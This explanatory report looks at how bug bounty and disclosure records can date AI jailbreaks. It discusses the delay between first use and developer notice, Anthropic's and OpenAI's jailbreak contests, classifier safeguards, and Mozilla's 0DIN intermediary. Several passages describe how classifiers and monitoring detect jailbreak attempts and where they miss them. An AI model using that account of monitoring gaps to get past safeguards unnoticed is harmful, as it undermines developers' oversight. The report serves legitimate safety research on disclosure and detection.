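# Bug bounty and disclosure records as evidence of when AI jailbreaks were found

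## The dates behind a jailbreak report

Companies that offer AI models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, use several safeguards. They train the models to decline dangerous requests, run classifiers (smaller AI systems that check exchanges and block those that look harmful), and search past use for patterns of misuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to produce what these safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks, and wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about its model Claude Fable 5, that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to them.

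A narrow jailbreak works only for a particular question or task, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a whole class of blocked requests. Anthropic ranks universal jailbreaks as the most concerning kind. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), the public rules of a scheme that pays for such findings, tests for them by requiring the technique to draw out answers to a list of harmful biological questions, which the company shows only to accepted participants.

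A bug bounty is a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws under published rules. Software companies have run bounties for many years, and AI developers have extended them to jailbreaks. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for one in biology from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026. Some bounties are contests with a fixed start, fixed target questions and usually a fixed end. Others are standing programs that accept reports continuously. Both kinds record the date each report arrives, so their records might help to estimate how long people could use a jailbreak before the developer noticed.

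Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected developer about a flaw first and the public later, on agreed terms. Until the public is told, the parties may observe an embargo, during which nobody may publish the report. Coordinated disclosure comes from software security, where a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University sometimes acts as a go-between for the person reporting a flaw and the vendor whose product contains it. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* separates the finder, who discovers the flaw, from the reporter, who notifies the vendor, although one person often does both. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a similar process for AI models, covering any unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope of the model's design.

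### Five dates on one timeline

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a new model version on day 0. On day 10, a user finds a jailbreak that works on it and tells nobody at the company. On day 24, a researcher independently gets the same jailbreak to work. She checks it, writes it up, and sends her report to an outside coordinator on day 31. The coordinator passes it to the developer on day 33, and the report becomes public on day 123, after a 90-day embargo.

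| Date | What happens | Day in the example | Does a bounty record hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, first use | Anyone first uses the jailbreak successfully against the deployed model | 10 | Never |
| F, first success | The person who later reports the jailbreak first makes it work | 24 | Rarely |
| R, report date | A program or coordinator receives the report | 31 | Always |
| N, developer notice | The developer first knows of the jailbreak, by any route | 33 | Sometimes |
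| P, publication date | The report becomes public | 123 | Only if publication follows |

Two intervals matter most. The reporting delay is R − F, the time for which the finder held a working jailbreak before reporting it: 7 days here. The discovery lag is N − U, the time for which the jailbreak was in use before the developer knew of it: 23 days. The two are easy to confuse, because a finder who waits a month before reporting does leave the developer in the dark for longer. But the reporting delay is only one part of the lag, as the following identity shows:

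N − U = (F − U) + (R − F) + (N − R)

In the example this is 23 = 14 + 7 + 2. F − U is the head start that earlier users had over the finder, R − F is the finder's own delay, and N − R is the time the report took to reach the developer after the program or coordinator received it. The equation holds whatever order the dates fall in, because F and R cancel on the right-hand side, so a term can be zero or negative. The publication date P is not in the equation and affects the lag only when the developer learns of the jailbreak from the publication itself. N and P are then the same day, and there may be no report date.

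### What a bounty record contains

HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programs for other firms, runs the reporting channel for Anthropic's program. HackerOne's *Hacker Reference*, the technical manual for software that retrieves reports from the platform, lists the date fields in each report. Every report has a creation time, which gives R. Other fields, which can be empty, give the times at which the program triaged the report (checked it and accepted it for handling), closed it, paid for it and disclosed it. No field records when the finder discovered the flaw, so a record holds F only in the rare cases where the finder mentions the date in the report's free text.

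Some of the timestamps also change, so an analyst who reads the record a year later may see different dates from one who read it in the first week. If a program reopens a report after triage, HackerOne resets the triage time, and the payment field shows only the most recent award.

N can be hard to determine. In a program that the developer runs itself, the developer receives the report as it is filed, so N should fall no later than about R. HackerOne also records the program's first activity on each report, but that timestamp doesn't prove that a person had read the report. In the manual's specimen record, which uses made-up data, it falls about half a second after the report's creation, while the report still counts as new. When a coordinator receives the report, R is the date of the report to the coordinator, and N is a later date that may be recorded only in the coordinator's correspondence.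 CERT/CC's *Report Management Interactions Between CVD Participants* describes a common variant in which the finder tries the vendor, fails to engage it, and only then turns to a coordinator, which leaves two candidate report dates.

F and U are missing outside HackerOne too. In CERT/CC's account of reporting, a finder discovers the flaw, analyzes it and decides whether to start the disclosure process, and CERT/CC marks each of these steps as hidden from the other parties. Together the steps make up the interval R − F. A finder who decides against reporting leaves no record, however long the jailbreak worked. For U, CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* acknowledges a hidden event at which a working exploit (a way to attack using the flaw) first exists, but leaves it out of the model because it is so hard to observe. Analysts nearly always infer that event from a later one, such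 as a published exploit or an attack that somebody noticed.

Earlier research on web bounties ran into the same limits. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) modeled disclosure on the platform Open Bug Bounty with five timestamps, only two of which always have a value. The later of those two is when the platform notifies the vendor. The patch date may never exist, because some vendors never fix their sites, and the public disclosure date is up to the person who found the flaw. A public patch date is probably even rarer for AI models that run on the developer's own servers. CERT/CC points out that a vendor who also operates the software can fix it without the public knowing.

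### Why the visible interval is a minimum

If the finder does supply F, then N − F is a lower bound on the discovery lag. The finder's first success against the deployed model is a use of the jailbreak, so U cannot be later than F. The lag is exactly N − F unless somebody else used the jailbreak before the finder, in which case it is longer by F − U, an amount that the finder and the developer may never learn. In the example, N − F is 9 days and the true lag is 23 days.

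CERT/CC's *Independent Discovery* collects several estimates of how often different people find the same flaw in ordinary software. Finifter and colleagues found that multiple parties had independently discovered 15 of 668 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser, or 2.25%. Ablon and Bogart, who studied a private stockpile of unpublished flaws, estimated that others discover and disclose about 5.7% within a year. Herr and Schneier estimated annual rediscovery rates of 11% to 20% for browsers and 22% for Android. These figures include only rediscoveries that came to light, so they leave out anyone who finds a flaw and quietly uses it, even though that person sets U.

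These rates cannot safely be applied to jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity, published after the return of Fable 5, includes a score for how easily an attacker could obtain a technique. The score ranges from techniques that are already public or very easy to find, to those that take months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. F − U could make up most of the lag for the easy techniques, and may well be zero for the hard ones.

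The bound applies only if the finder succeeded against something the public could use. Anthropic's program normally gives participants a test version that matches the model and classifiers in live service, but the company occasionally runs targeted programs on classifiers it hopes to launch later. A jailbreak found in one of those programs may have an F and an R but no U, because the weakness may never have reached the public.

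### When the developer knows before the report

A developer can learn of a jailbreak before anyone reports it. Under CERT/CC's model, a vendor counts as aware of a flaw whether it learned of it through internal testing, a researcher or incident analysis, and N follows the same rule. One of the aims Anthropic lists for its bounty is to test its monitoring systems' ability to detect vulnerabilities. If the monitoring works as intended, it could detect a jailbreak while the finder is still refining it.

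Suppose that, in the invented case, the developer's monitoring flags the jailbreak on day 28, three days before the researcher files her report. N − R is then −3, and the discovery lag becomes 14 + 7 − 3 = 18 days. The reporting delay is still 7 days, but the developer was unaware of the jailbreak for only 4 of them. An analyst who saw only the bounty record and assumed that N equals R would overstate the lag by 3 days. If the monitoring had caught the first user on day 20, before the researcher had succeeded, N − F would be −4, which is still a true lower bound but a useless one.

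A developer can also learn of a jailbreak from a third party. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on the model after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic said in a statement that month that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak, and that the company had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the concern. Anthropic did not announce its HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 until June 30, so the program's records cannot contain the date Anthropic first heard of this one.

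### How firm is a first success?

Finders may not be able to name a single day for F, because models choose their words partly at random and a prompt that fails in the morning may work in the afternoon. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reported that prompts flipped between refusal and compliance at a mean rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and 19.4% at temperature 1. A single try misclassified 7.6% of prompts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) found that some models vary even at temperature 0, where the same prompt should in principle always produce the same answer. A jailbreak that works one time in ten, tried once a day, takes ten days on average to succeed. F also depends on what counts as success. The rules in OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to clear all ten test questions, $10,000 to the first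 team to clear them with several prompts, and smaller discretionary awards for partial wins. A finder might manage a partial win weeks before a reliable universal jailbreak, and could honestly give either day as F. Finder and developer may also disagree on whether a jailbreak succeeded. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covered a hacker who claimed one shortly after that model's launch, which Anthropic said was not a real jailbreak.

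### The age of a technique and the age of a model version

A jailbreak technique can be much older than the model it works on. Developers replace their models every few months, and a new version can be vulnerable to an old technique on the day of its release (Mozilla's 0DIN, an outside platform that pays for jailbreak reports, tests new models for this). In such cases, somebody devised the technique before the developer released the version, and only the release date limits how long the jailbreak can have worked against that version.

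If the technique in the invented case had been circulating for 300 days before the release, it would be 333 days old when the developer receives the report on day 33, but it would have worked against this version for at most 33 days. It would be wrong to call it a jailbreak that went unnoticed for eleven months, and the developer may already have known of it from earlier models. But a developer that knew the technique from an earlier model did not necessarily know that it still worked on the new one. U and N therefore need to refer to the same version, and the lag can then be no longer than the time since that version's release. For example, the method Amazon's researchers found can have worked against the public release of Fable 5 for only about three days before the government acted.

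A version in this sense includes the safeguards as well as the model. When Fable 5 came back under the same name on July 1, it had a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. A finder who got past the safeguards in June would have had to start again in July. Bounty rules can have the same effect. Anthropic's test version is updated to match whatever is live on its most advanced model, so a finder who works for several months may first succeed on one version and file the report on another. OpenAI ended testing of GPT-5.5 in its biology program on July 27, 2026, and left only GPT-5.6 in scope. A finder whose jailbreak had worked on GPT-5.5 in June would then have had to make it work on GPT-5.6, with a new F, before it could count.

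## Programs run by AI developers

AI developers have paid for jailbreaks through both contests and standing programs, which differ in the dates they can supply. A contest usually runs on a system the developer has set up for it. The developer logs every session, knows when it opened access and has fixed the questions in advance, so it can search the logs for the first conversation in which a participant met the winning standard. The logs therefore give F, the date the jailbreak was found, even if the participant has forgotten it. In a standing program, the finder may have worked for months on an ordinary account that nobody has connected with the report, so the developer can be sure of the date the report arrived, R, but often of no earlier date.

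For dating jailbreaks, logged access matters more than a fixed end date. A participant in Anthropic's standing program who works only on the test version is logged in the same way as a contestant. But developers keep these logs private, so outside analysts have to rely on what developers publish. So far Anthropic has mostly published total hours, counts of findings, and the finders' own estimates of how long they worked.

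### Anthropic's 2024 contest

In August 2024 Anthropic announced a contest to test safeguards it had not yet released, with rewards of up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and ran into the classifiers at least three times. Over two months, participants tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by a prototype set of classifiers, answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well on a list of key details as the answers of a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak had to produce passing answers to all ten questions.

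No participant succeeded. They filed 113 reports, nine of which passed on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report passed on more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. The choice of questions made a large difference, since more than 30 reports passed on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, nearly all of it for partial successes.

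For most of the contest, participants could submit a jailbreak, learn which of their answers had passed, and submit once more. One finding could therefore have two report dates, and an analyst would need to know which one is in the record.

The researchers traced one apparent universal jailbreak to an installation error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer. The classifiers had worked as intended, so the report did not count against them. The distinction between a classifier failure and an installation error matters less for estimating how long a weakness was usable, since a user of a live system with the same error would have received the text anyway.

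The contest also has no U, because the prototype was never on sale. It would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the figure of 3,000 hours from usage logs. They counted the fixed-length blocks of time in which each participant had used the system, then calibrated the totals against a survey of participants. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000" reflects the low end of the range. They warn that the estimate may still be too high because it relies on self-reported hours.

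### The public demo of February 2025

From February 3 to February 10, 2025, Anthropic ran a public demo in which anyone could try to jailbreak a newer version of its Constitutional Classifiers system. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which the company updated during the demo, describes eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. An automated grader told participants whether they had passed. On February 5, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

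A participant first cleared all eight levels of Anthropic's jailbreak challenge on the sixth day, which was February 8 if February 3 counts as the first. Four participants had done so by the end of the seventh day. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline, because the borderline one's finder had to supply parts of the last answer and rework the technique for some other questions. The other two participants got answers to every question, but neither had a single technique that met the contest's definition of universal. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts the winners as four teams, since one entry came from a pair. The teams received $55,000 in total.

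The post gives the day of the first full pass, but it gives only a two-day window, the sixth or seventh day, for the first universal jailbreak. An analyst can therefore determine F for a universal jailbreak only to within those two days, although Anthropic's logs presumably record the exact minute.

The grader introduced a small error. Anthropic found that the grader had refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of fourth-level submissions. Most users ran it again. In total, 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run. In any contest of this kind, the logged F is when the grader accepted an answer, which can be later than when the model gave it.

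Anthropic reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours, counting only people who passed at least one level. All 13,960 users together spent more than 10,000 hours on more than 800,000 chats. The rate of universal jailbreaks per hour is almost three times as high on the narrower count. That count is probably the better guide to what people with some skill can do, although it leaves out any skilled person who gave up on the first level.

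The demo differed too much from ordinary use for the sixth day to indicate how long jailbreaks take to appear there. Some conditions made the demo easier. Thousands of people started on it within the same week, knew exactly which questions counted, and could check each answer with the grader. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could test dangerous instructions only by trying to follow them. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live product it could have investigated users who kept setting them off and updated the classifiers. Other conditions made the demo harder, since ordinary use has no closing date and lets an attacker choose the question. The effect of the prize money is also visible in the timeline, since the first full pass came about three days after Anthropic announced the prizes.

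A contest measures the time until the first successful jailbreak, whereas a discovery lag runs from that success until the developer learns of it. When participants submit their answers to the developer's own grader, the developer can learn of a success almost as soon as it happens, which leaves almost no lag to measure.

### A bound from 3,000 hours without a success

A contest that nobody wins still puts a limit on how easy the jailbreak was to find. Let λ be the number of universal jailbreaks that participants find per hour of work, and suppose that λ is constant and that every hour is an independent try. The chance of finding none in T hours is then e^(−λT). Setting this chance equal to 5% gives:

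λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For T = 3,000 hours, the 95% upper bound is 3/3,000, or about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. If the true rate were higher, a contest of this length would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. With the mean estimate of 4,720 hours, the bound falls to about one per 1,570 hours.

The lack of a winner is weaker evidence than it may sound. Participants in the February demo found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. The demo used different classifiers and questions, but if the 2024 prototype had been equally easy to break, a 3,000-hour contest would still have had about a 44% chance of ending without a winner (e^(−3,000/3,700) ≈ 0.44).

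The 3,000 hours also can't be treated as independent tries, because some participants were far more skilled than others and each person's early failures taught them what to try next. If the 3,000-hour figure is right, the 183 active participants spent an average of about 16 hours each. Suppose that a universal jailbreak takes one person 30 hours of continuous work. Then 183 people who each stop after 16 hours will never find one, while 30 people who each work for 100 hours could find several, even though both groups work about 3,000 hours in total. Participants also duplicate each other's efforts, so a hundred people who spend their first hour on the same well-known trick test only one idea.

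Counting people avoids some of these problems, since participants mostly worked apart. None of the 183 found a universal jailbreak, so the upper bound on the success rate is 3/183, or about one participant in 61. This bound applies to people like those Anthropic chose, working for about as long and for similar rewards. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants represent only a subset of potential attackers. They add that participants were paid once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, and might have found stronger attacks if they'd had a reason to continue.

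### Findings against later safeguards

Anthropic later paid for jailbreaks against several newer sets of classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them, using eight target questions and top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. It counts a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The finders themselves reported the times in the last column.

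| Safeguards | Model | Attempts | High-risk findings | Per 1,000 attempts | Reported working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 27 hours on average, for the four that answered all eight questions |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 100 hours, for the one that answered all eight |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 33 hours on average, for all five |
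| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 30 hours, for the only finding |

These working times are the closest Anthropic's published results come to F, but they are durations without dates. A 30-hour search takes less than a week full-time and 15 weeks at two hours a week. To determine F, an analyst would also need to know when the finder began and how the work was spread out. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues required participants to document how they developed each attack and estimate how long it took, so Anthropic may have enough detail to determine F for individual reports.

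The averages also cover only people who succeeded. On the production system, one participant made a high-risk finding after 30 hours, but all participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. Most people who worked on that system for 30 hours would not have made such a finding. With a single finding, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 4.7 divided by the total hours worked, or one high-risk finding per 370 hours. No jailbreak answered all eight questions, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one such jailbreak per 580 hours.

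A bounty record can miss universal jailbreaks that other testers find. No participant in the bounty found a jailbreak that answered all the questions on the two-stage system in the required detail. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's record of more than half a million attempts therefore contained no universal jailbreak, although the system was vulnerable to several at the time. An analyst who used only the bounty would have had neither an F nor an R for any of them.

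Invited organizations did most of the testing of Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organizations and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total testing the safeguards in the weeks before release, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. On June 30 Anthropic said that there was still none. It did not give a more exact number of hours, so the upper bound on the rate of discovery is loose. The bound would be one universal jailbreak per 670 hours if testing took 2,000 hours, and one per 3,000 hours if it took 9,000. The result covers only universal jailbreaks, so it excludes the narrower technique that Amazon's researchers found.

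### From contests to standing programs

In May 2025 Anthropic ran another short contest on unreleased classifiers for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The contest ended on May 18, and four days later its participants moved to a new invite-only program for Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). That program became the standing program on HackerOne and admits new participants on a rolling basis.

In the same update, Anthropic began to accept reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats from people who had not found the jailbreaks themselves but had seen them on social media or other public forums. Such jailbreaks are published before they are reported. The date of the post can be more useful than the report date, R, because a technique that worked when it was posted must have been first used by that day. The reporter would still need to show that it worked on the model when it was posted, not just when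 it was reported.

Anthropic's second program, for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, takes reports from any security researcher. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch its most important submission channels around the clock. If the team works as planned, the time between R and when a person at the company reads the report should shrink to hours, at least for this program.

Anthropic's proposed draft severity scale for these jailbreaks runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and a rating depends partly on when it is made. One criterion is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools available at the time of assessment. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a famous software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would rate zero today. An analyst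 who kept only the severe reports would therefore be selecting partly by date, and might exclude old jailbreaks that were dangerous at the time.

OpenAI's biology bounties followed a similar path. OpenAI announced the first in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) on July 17, 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user. Participants had to find one prompt that would get the agent to answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety from a clean chat, and testing began on July 29. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set the same challenge for GPT-5, with applications from August 25 and testing from September 16. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five questions and opened to applications on April 23, 2026. In July 2026 OpenAI turned this contest into a continuing private program.

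The first two of these bounties had a fixed start, but when OpenAI invited applications, the models were already in public use and applicants had to have their own ChatGPT accounts. A person could have found a working jailbreak for GPT-5 in August, applied, and entered it on the first day of testing in September. Such a contest would record no F earlier than its official opening, although the true F could be several weeks earlier. Anthropic's contests on unreleased classifiers don't have this problem, because nobody could reach the system before Anthropic granted access.

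OpenAI's announcements are invitations to participate, so they contain rules but no results. When OpenAI announced the continuing program, it did not mention whether anyone had earned the reward for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's contests provide more evidence, because outsiders know the approximate hours spent and the number of successes.

### Where a jailbreak report can go

Most AI companies don't run a comparable program, and even the two that do exclude jailbreaks from their broader bounties. OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026 but put jailbreaks out of scope, referring researchers to the private campaigns it occasionally runs on particular harms. It may still consider a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a clear fix. Anthropic's rules for its general security bounty, published in May 2026, also exclude jailbreaks and give an email address for reporting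 them. The date of an emailed report doesn't appear in the bounty platform's records. If the company later asks the sender to file through HackerOne, the platform will show a creation date later than that of the email.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how common such rules are. They selected 264 companies with substantial AI products from lists by the market research firm Gartner and collected every public policy on reporting vulnerabilities they could find. They also used archived copies to trace how the policies had changed.

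Of the 264 vendors, 36% had no public channel for reports. Another 40% paid for reports, about 16% accepted them without payment, and the rest offered little more than a contact address. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI-specific problems. Among companies that build models, 48% mentioned AI vulnerabilities or products, and only 8% lacked a reporting channel.

Policies accepted jailbreaks less often than most other AI problems. Three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them. Prompt injection (text an attacker plants for a model to follow as an instruction) was in scope in ten of 14 mentions, and model extraction (the theft of a model's inner workings) was in scope in nine of ten. Eleven policies are too few for a precise percentage. The count may also understate how many companies pay for jailbreaks, because ten of the vendors ran private programs whose scope Piao and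 colleagues could not see, and a company can exclude jailbreaks from its main policy but pay for them elsewhere.

Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely, though it runs a separate reward program for reports of abuse. Microsoft had a severity table for AI flaws, and Piao and colleagues found that it had revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the sample, mostly to change how it evaluates and prices reports. Five of the companies that excluded some type of AI problem gave a lack of reproducibility as a reason, which is a particular obstacle for jailbreaks that work only some of the time.

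Google's first reason makes sense if a bounty is meant to protect users from attackers, because a person who jailbreaks a chatbot in their own session hasn't broken into anyone else's account. The reason is less convincing for the harms that Anthropic and OpenAI pay to prevent, where the danger is what the user might do with the answer.

These rules determine which jailbreaks leave a dated record. The bounties that pay for jailbreaks concentrate on biological and chemical weapons and, since the summer of 2026, on cyberattacks. A jailbreak that produces hate speech or instructions for fraud may have worked on many models for months while no program would have logged a report of it. The rules have also changed often. Piao and colleagues identified 205 AI-related changes by 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025, and more than 57% of them concerned scope or eligibility. If a company's jailbreak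 reports double from one year to the next, an analyst should check whether the company widened its program's scope before concluding that people found more jailbreaks.

### Using a bounty to test monitoring

A bounty could also measure how quickly a developer notices a working jailbreak without help, which outsiders can hardly ever observe. Anthropic's standing program aims partly to test its monitoring, and the company can read F from a participant's sessions on the test version. If A is the time of the first internal alert about the jailbreak, the detection time is A − F. In the earlier invented case, an alert on day 28 would give a detection time of 4 days. With enough participants, Anthropic could work out what share of jailbreaks its monitoring catches before a report arrives, and how long detection takes. It would also have to count the jailbreaks that monitoring never caught, since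 an average over the detected ones alone would make the monitoring look better than it is.

The result would depend heavily on what counts as an alert. People who search for a jailbreak set off the classifiers repeatedly before they succeed. In Anthropic's later tests, Cunningham and colleagues used this pattern to identify serious participants, counting only queries from users for whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of requests. Such an account would stand out long before its user had a working jailbreak, so A − F could easily be negative. But this kind of alert shows that the developer noticed the attempts, not that it noticed the successful jailbreak. Someone who gets a finished jailbreak from a friend or a forum leaves few failed attempts, so detection would probably take longer than it does for bounty participants.

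The test version's only authorized use is red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards), so a monitoring system that flagged every conversation on it would appear to work perfectly. A fairer test would mix participants' sessions with ordinary traffic, hide from reviewers which accounts belong to participants, and count false alarms as well as detections.

The rules for OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 bounties have the opposite effect. A winning prompt must get all its answers without triggering moderation, so the winning reports leave out any jailbreak that moderation caught at the time. Detection times from these reports alone would make OpenAI's monitoring look slower than it is, but they could still show how long later log reviews take to find what moderation missed.

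Anthropic states the aim in its program rules but gives no result. Cunningham and colleagues report how long finders worked but not when monitoring first raised an alert, and Anthropic's account of the February 2025 demo has no alert times either. The program's terms would allow the company to release the alert times, since participants agree that Anthropic may publish the data they submit for safety research. Even a single table with F, A and R for each accepted report, and no details of the techniques, would let outsiders see how often monitoring raised an alert before the finder reported the jailbreak.

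## Mozilla's 0DIN program

Mozilla launched the 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN) in June 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Jailbreak*. 0DIN pays for reports of flaws in other companies' AI models, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can take it to 0DIN instead of the developer. 0DIN then checks the report and agrees on a contract with the researcher before it approaches the developer. The report date R can therefore be weeks before the developer notice N, although the two are usually almost the same in a developer's own program.

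Mozilla's launch announcement for 0DIN, *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility*, cites two predecessors in ordinary software security, iDefense's Vulnerability Contributor Program (2002) and TippingPoint's Zero Day Initiative (2005). Both paid for flaws in many vendors' products and acted as intermediaries between researchers and vendors. Platforms such as HackerOne later made it easier for vendors to take reports directly. Mozilla objected that some AI companies on these platforms paid only for flaws in supporting software, and that others ran temporary bounties that helped only their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since opened standing programs for jailbreaks, but these pay for only a few kinds of harm.

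### Who reports to 0DIN, and what it can see

Almost any adult can register, though not employees of the company whose model has the flaw. 0DIN invites both security professionals and enthusiasts, but a small group submits many of the reports. On the leaderboard in 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty*, which 0DIN describes as a ranking by accepted submissions, the top five contributors have 157, 89, 59, 49 and 43 submissions, 397 in total. An analyst trying to recover missing dates could therefore learn a lot by asking a few people, although one of the five is anonymous.

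0DIN doesn't operate the models that its contributors attack, so it has only what the finder submits and the results of its own checks. Anthropic, by contrast, can look up a bounty participant's sessions on its test version and find the first success, F. 0DIN also can't search a developer's past traffic for earlier uses of the same jailbreak, so it can't look for U, the date of first use.

A single report to 0DIN can also concern several developers. AVID (2026), a public database of AI flaws, includes a report copied from 0DIN that lists seven models from five companies. Such a report has one R but up to five dates for N, because one developer might have noticed the jailbreak months before another first heard of it from 0DIN. An analyst would have to calculate the discovery lag separately for each company.

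0DIN accepts some reports that a model's developer would reject. Google, for example, excludes jailbreaks from its AI bounty, but 0DIN accepts jailbreaks of Google's models. 0DIN may hold the only dated record of such a jailbreak. Its records are therefore valuable for estimating how long jailbreaks last, if the analyst knows which event each date refers to.

### One submission, step by step

0DIN's terms, last updated on October 2, 2026, set out the following process. Some of the dates exist only in correspondence, and 0DIN doesn't promise to publish them.

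| Step | Time limit | Date created | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finder sends a short abstract (optional) | None | Abstract date | Finder and 0DIN |
| 0DIN answers whether the flaw is in scope and gives a likely reward range | 3 business days | Date of the answer | Finder and 0DIN |
| The finder submits the full report | None | Report date, R | Finder and 0DIN |
| 0DIN tries to validate the report | About 2 weeks, longer for complex cases | Dates of review and decision | Finder and 0DIN |
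| The finder and 0DIN agree a contract | None | Contract date | Finder and 0DIN |
| 0DIN tries to contact the vendor and gives an overview | None | Date of each attempt, and N if the vendor did not already know | 0DIN, and the vendor if the message arrives |
| The vendor opts in to the full report | None | Date of the opt-in | 0DIN and the vendor |

Finders submit an abstract before the full report, so there are two possible report dates. The full report's date is the better choice for R, because the abstract contains only a high-level description and a list of the affected models, which would not normally be enough to reproduce the jailbreak. The abstract's date is still worth keeping, because a finder has presumably made the jailbreak work before describing it. F should therefore be no later than the abstract's date. If the finder waits two weeks for an answer before writing the full report,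 F should be at least two weeks before R.

0DIN receives full reports through a web portal. Figueroa (2024), in *0Din Portal Launch*, explained that the portal keeps a timeline of when 0DIN created, reviewed, and accepted or denied each entry, along with a log of every action. The finder can also get an email at each stage, and so may have a second record of the dates. Researchers can see only their own submissions and those that 0DIN has published. For the first few months of the program, until the portal opened in October 2024, researchers sent their findings by email. For those reports, R may be the date of an email, and the portal could show a later date if 0DIN entered the report afterwards.

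Validation is the only long step with a target time. According to Figueroa, at least two members of 0DIN's team review each report, and 0DIN aims to finish within two weeks. It tells the finder early on if it needs more time. During validation, the finder must keep the details confidential, and 0DIN's process does not yet require anyone to tell the developer.

The next step is a contract, and the terms set no deadline for agreeing to it. 0DIN commits to submitting payment within 30 days of the agreement, so a finder who has lost the contract can estimate its date from a bank statement. If the finder declines to sign or 0DIN rejects the report, the report can have an R but no N from 0DIN, because the terms provide for contacting the vendor only after a contract is agreed.

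After the contract, 0DIN looks for a registered security contact on the vendor's website. If it finds none, it tries five standard addresses, including security@, support@ and info@. The first message gives only an overview, and a vendor that responds can opt in to the full report.

It can therefore be hard to choose one day for N. An overview sent to a general support inbox may wait for days before it reaches someone who understands it. N should be the day a responsible person at the company read the overview, because the company knew from then on that the jailbreak existed. But the company may not be able to reproduce or block the jailbreak until it has the full report, so an analyst studying how quickly developers fix jailbreaks should also record the date the full report arrived.

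The effect on the discovery lag can be large. Suppose that the researcher in the invented case, who first succeeded on day 24 and reported on day 31, had gone to 0DIN. If validation takes the full two weeks, it ends on day 45. If she and 0DIN agree a contract on day 52, and the developer reads 0DIN's overview on day 54, then N − R is 23 days instead of 2. The discovery lag becomes 14 + 7 + 23 = 44 days instead of 23. The finder was no slower than before, since her reporting delay is still 7 days, but the developer learned of the jailbreak three weeks later. (Only the two weeks for validation come from 0DIN's terms. The other intervals are assumptions, and real ones could be shorter or much longer.)

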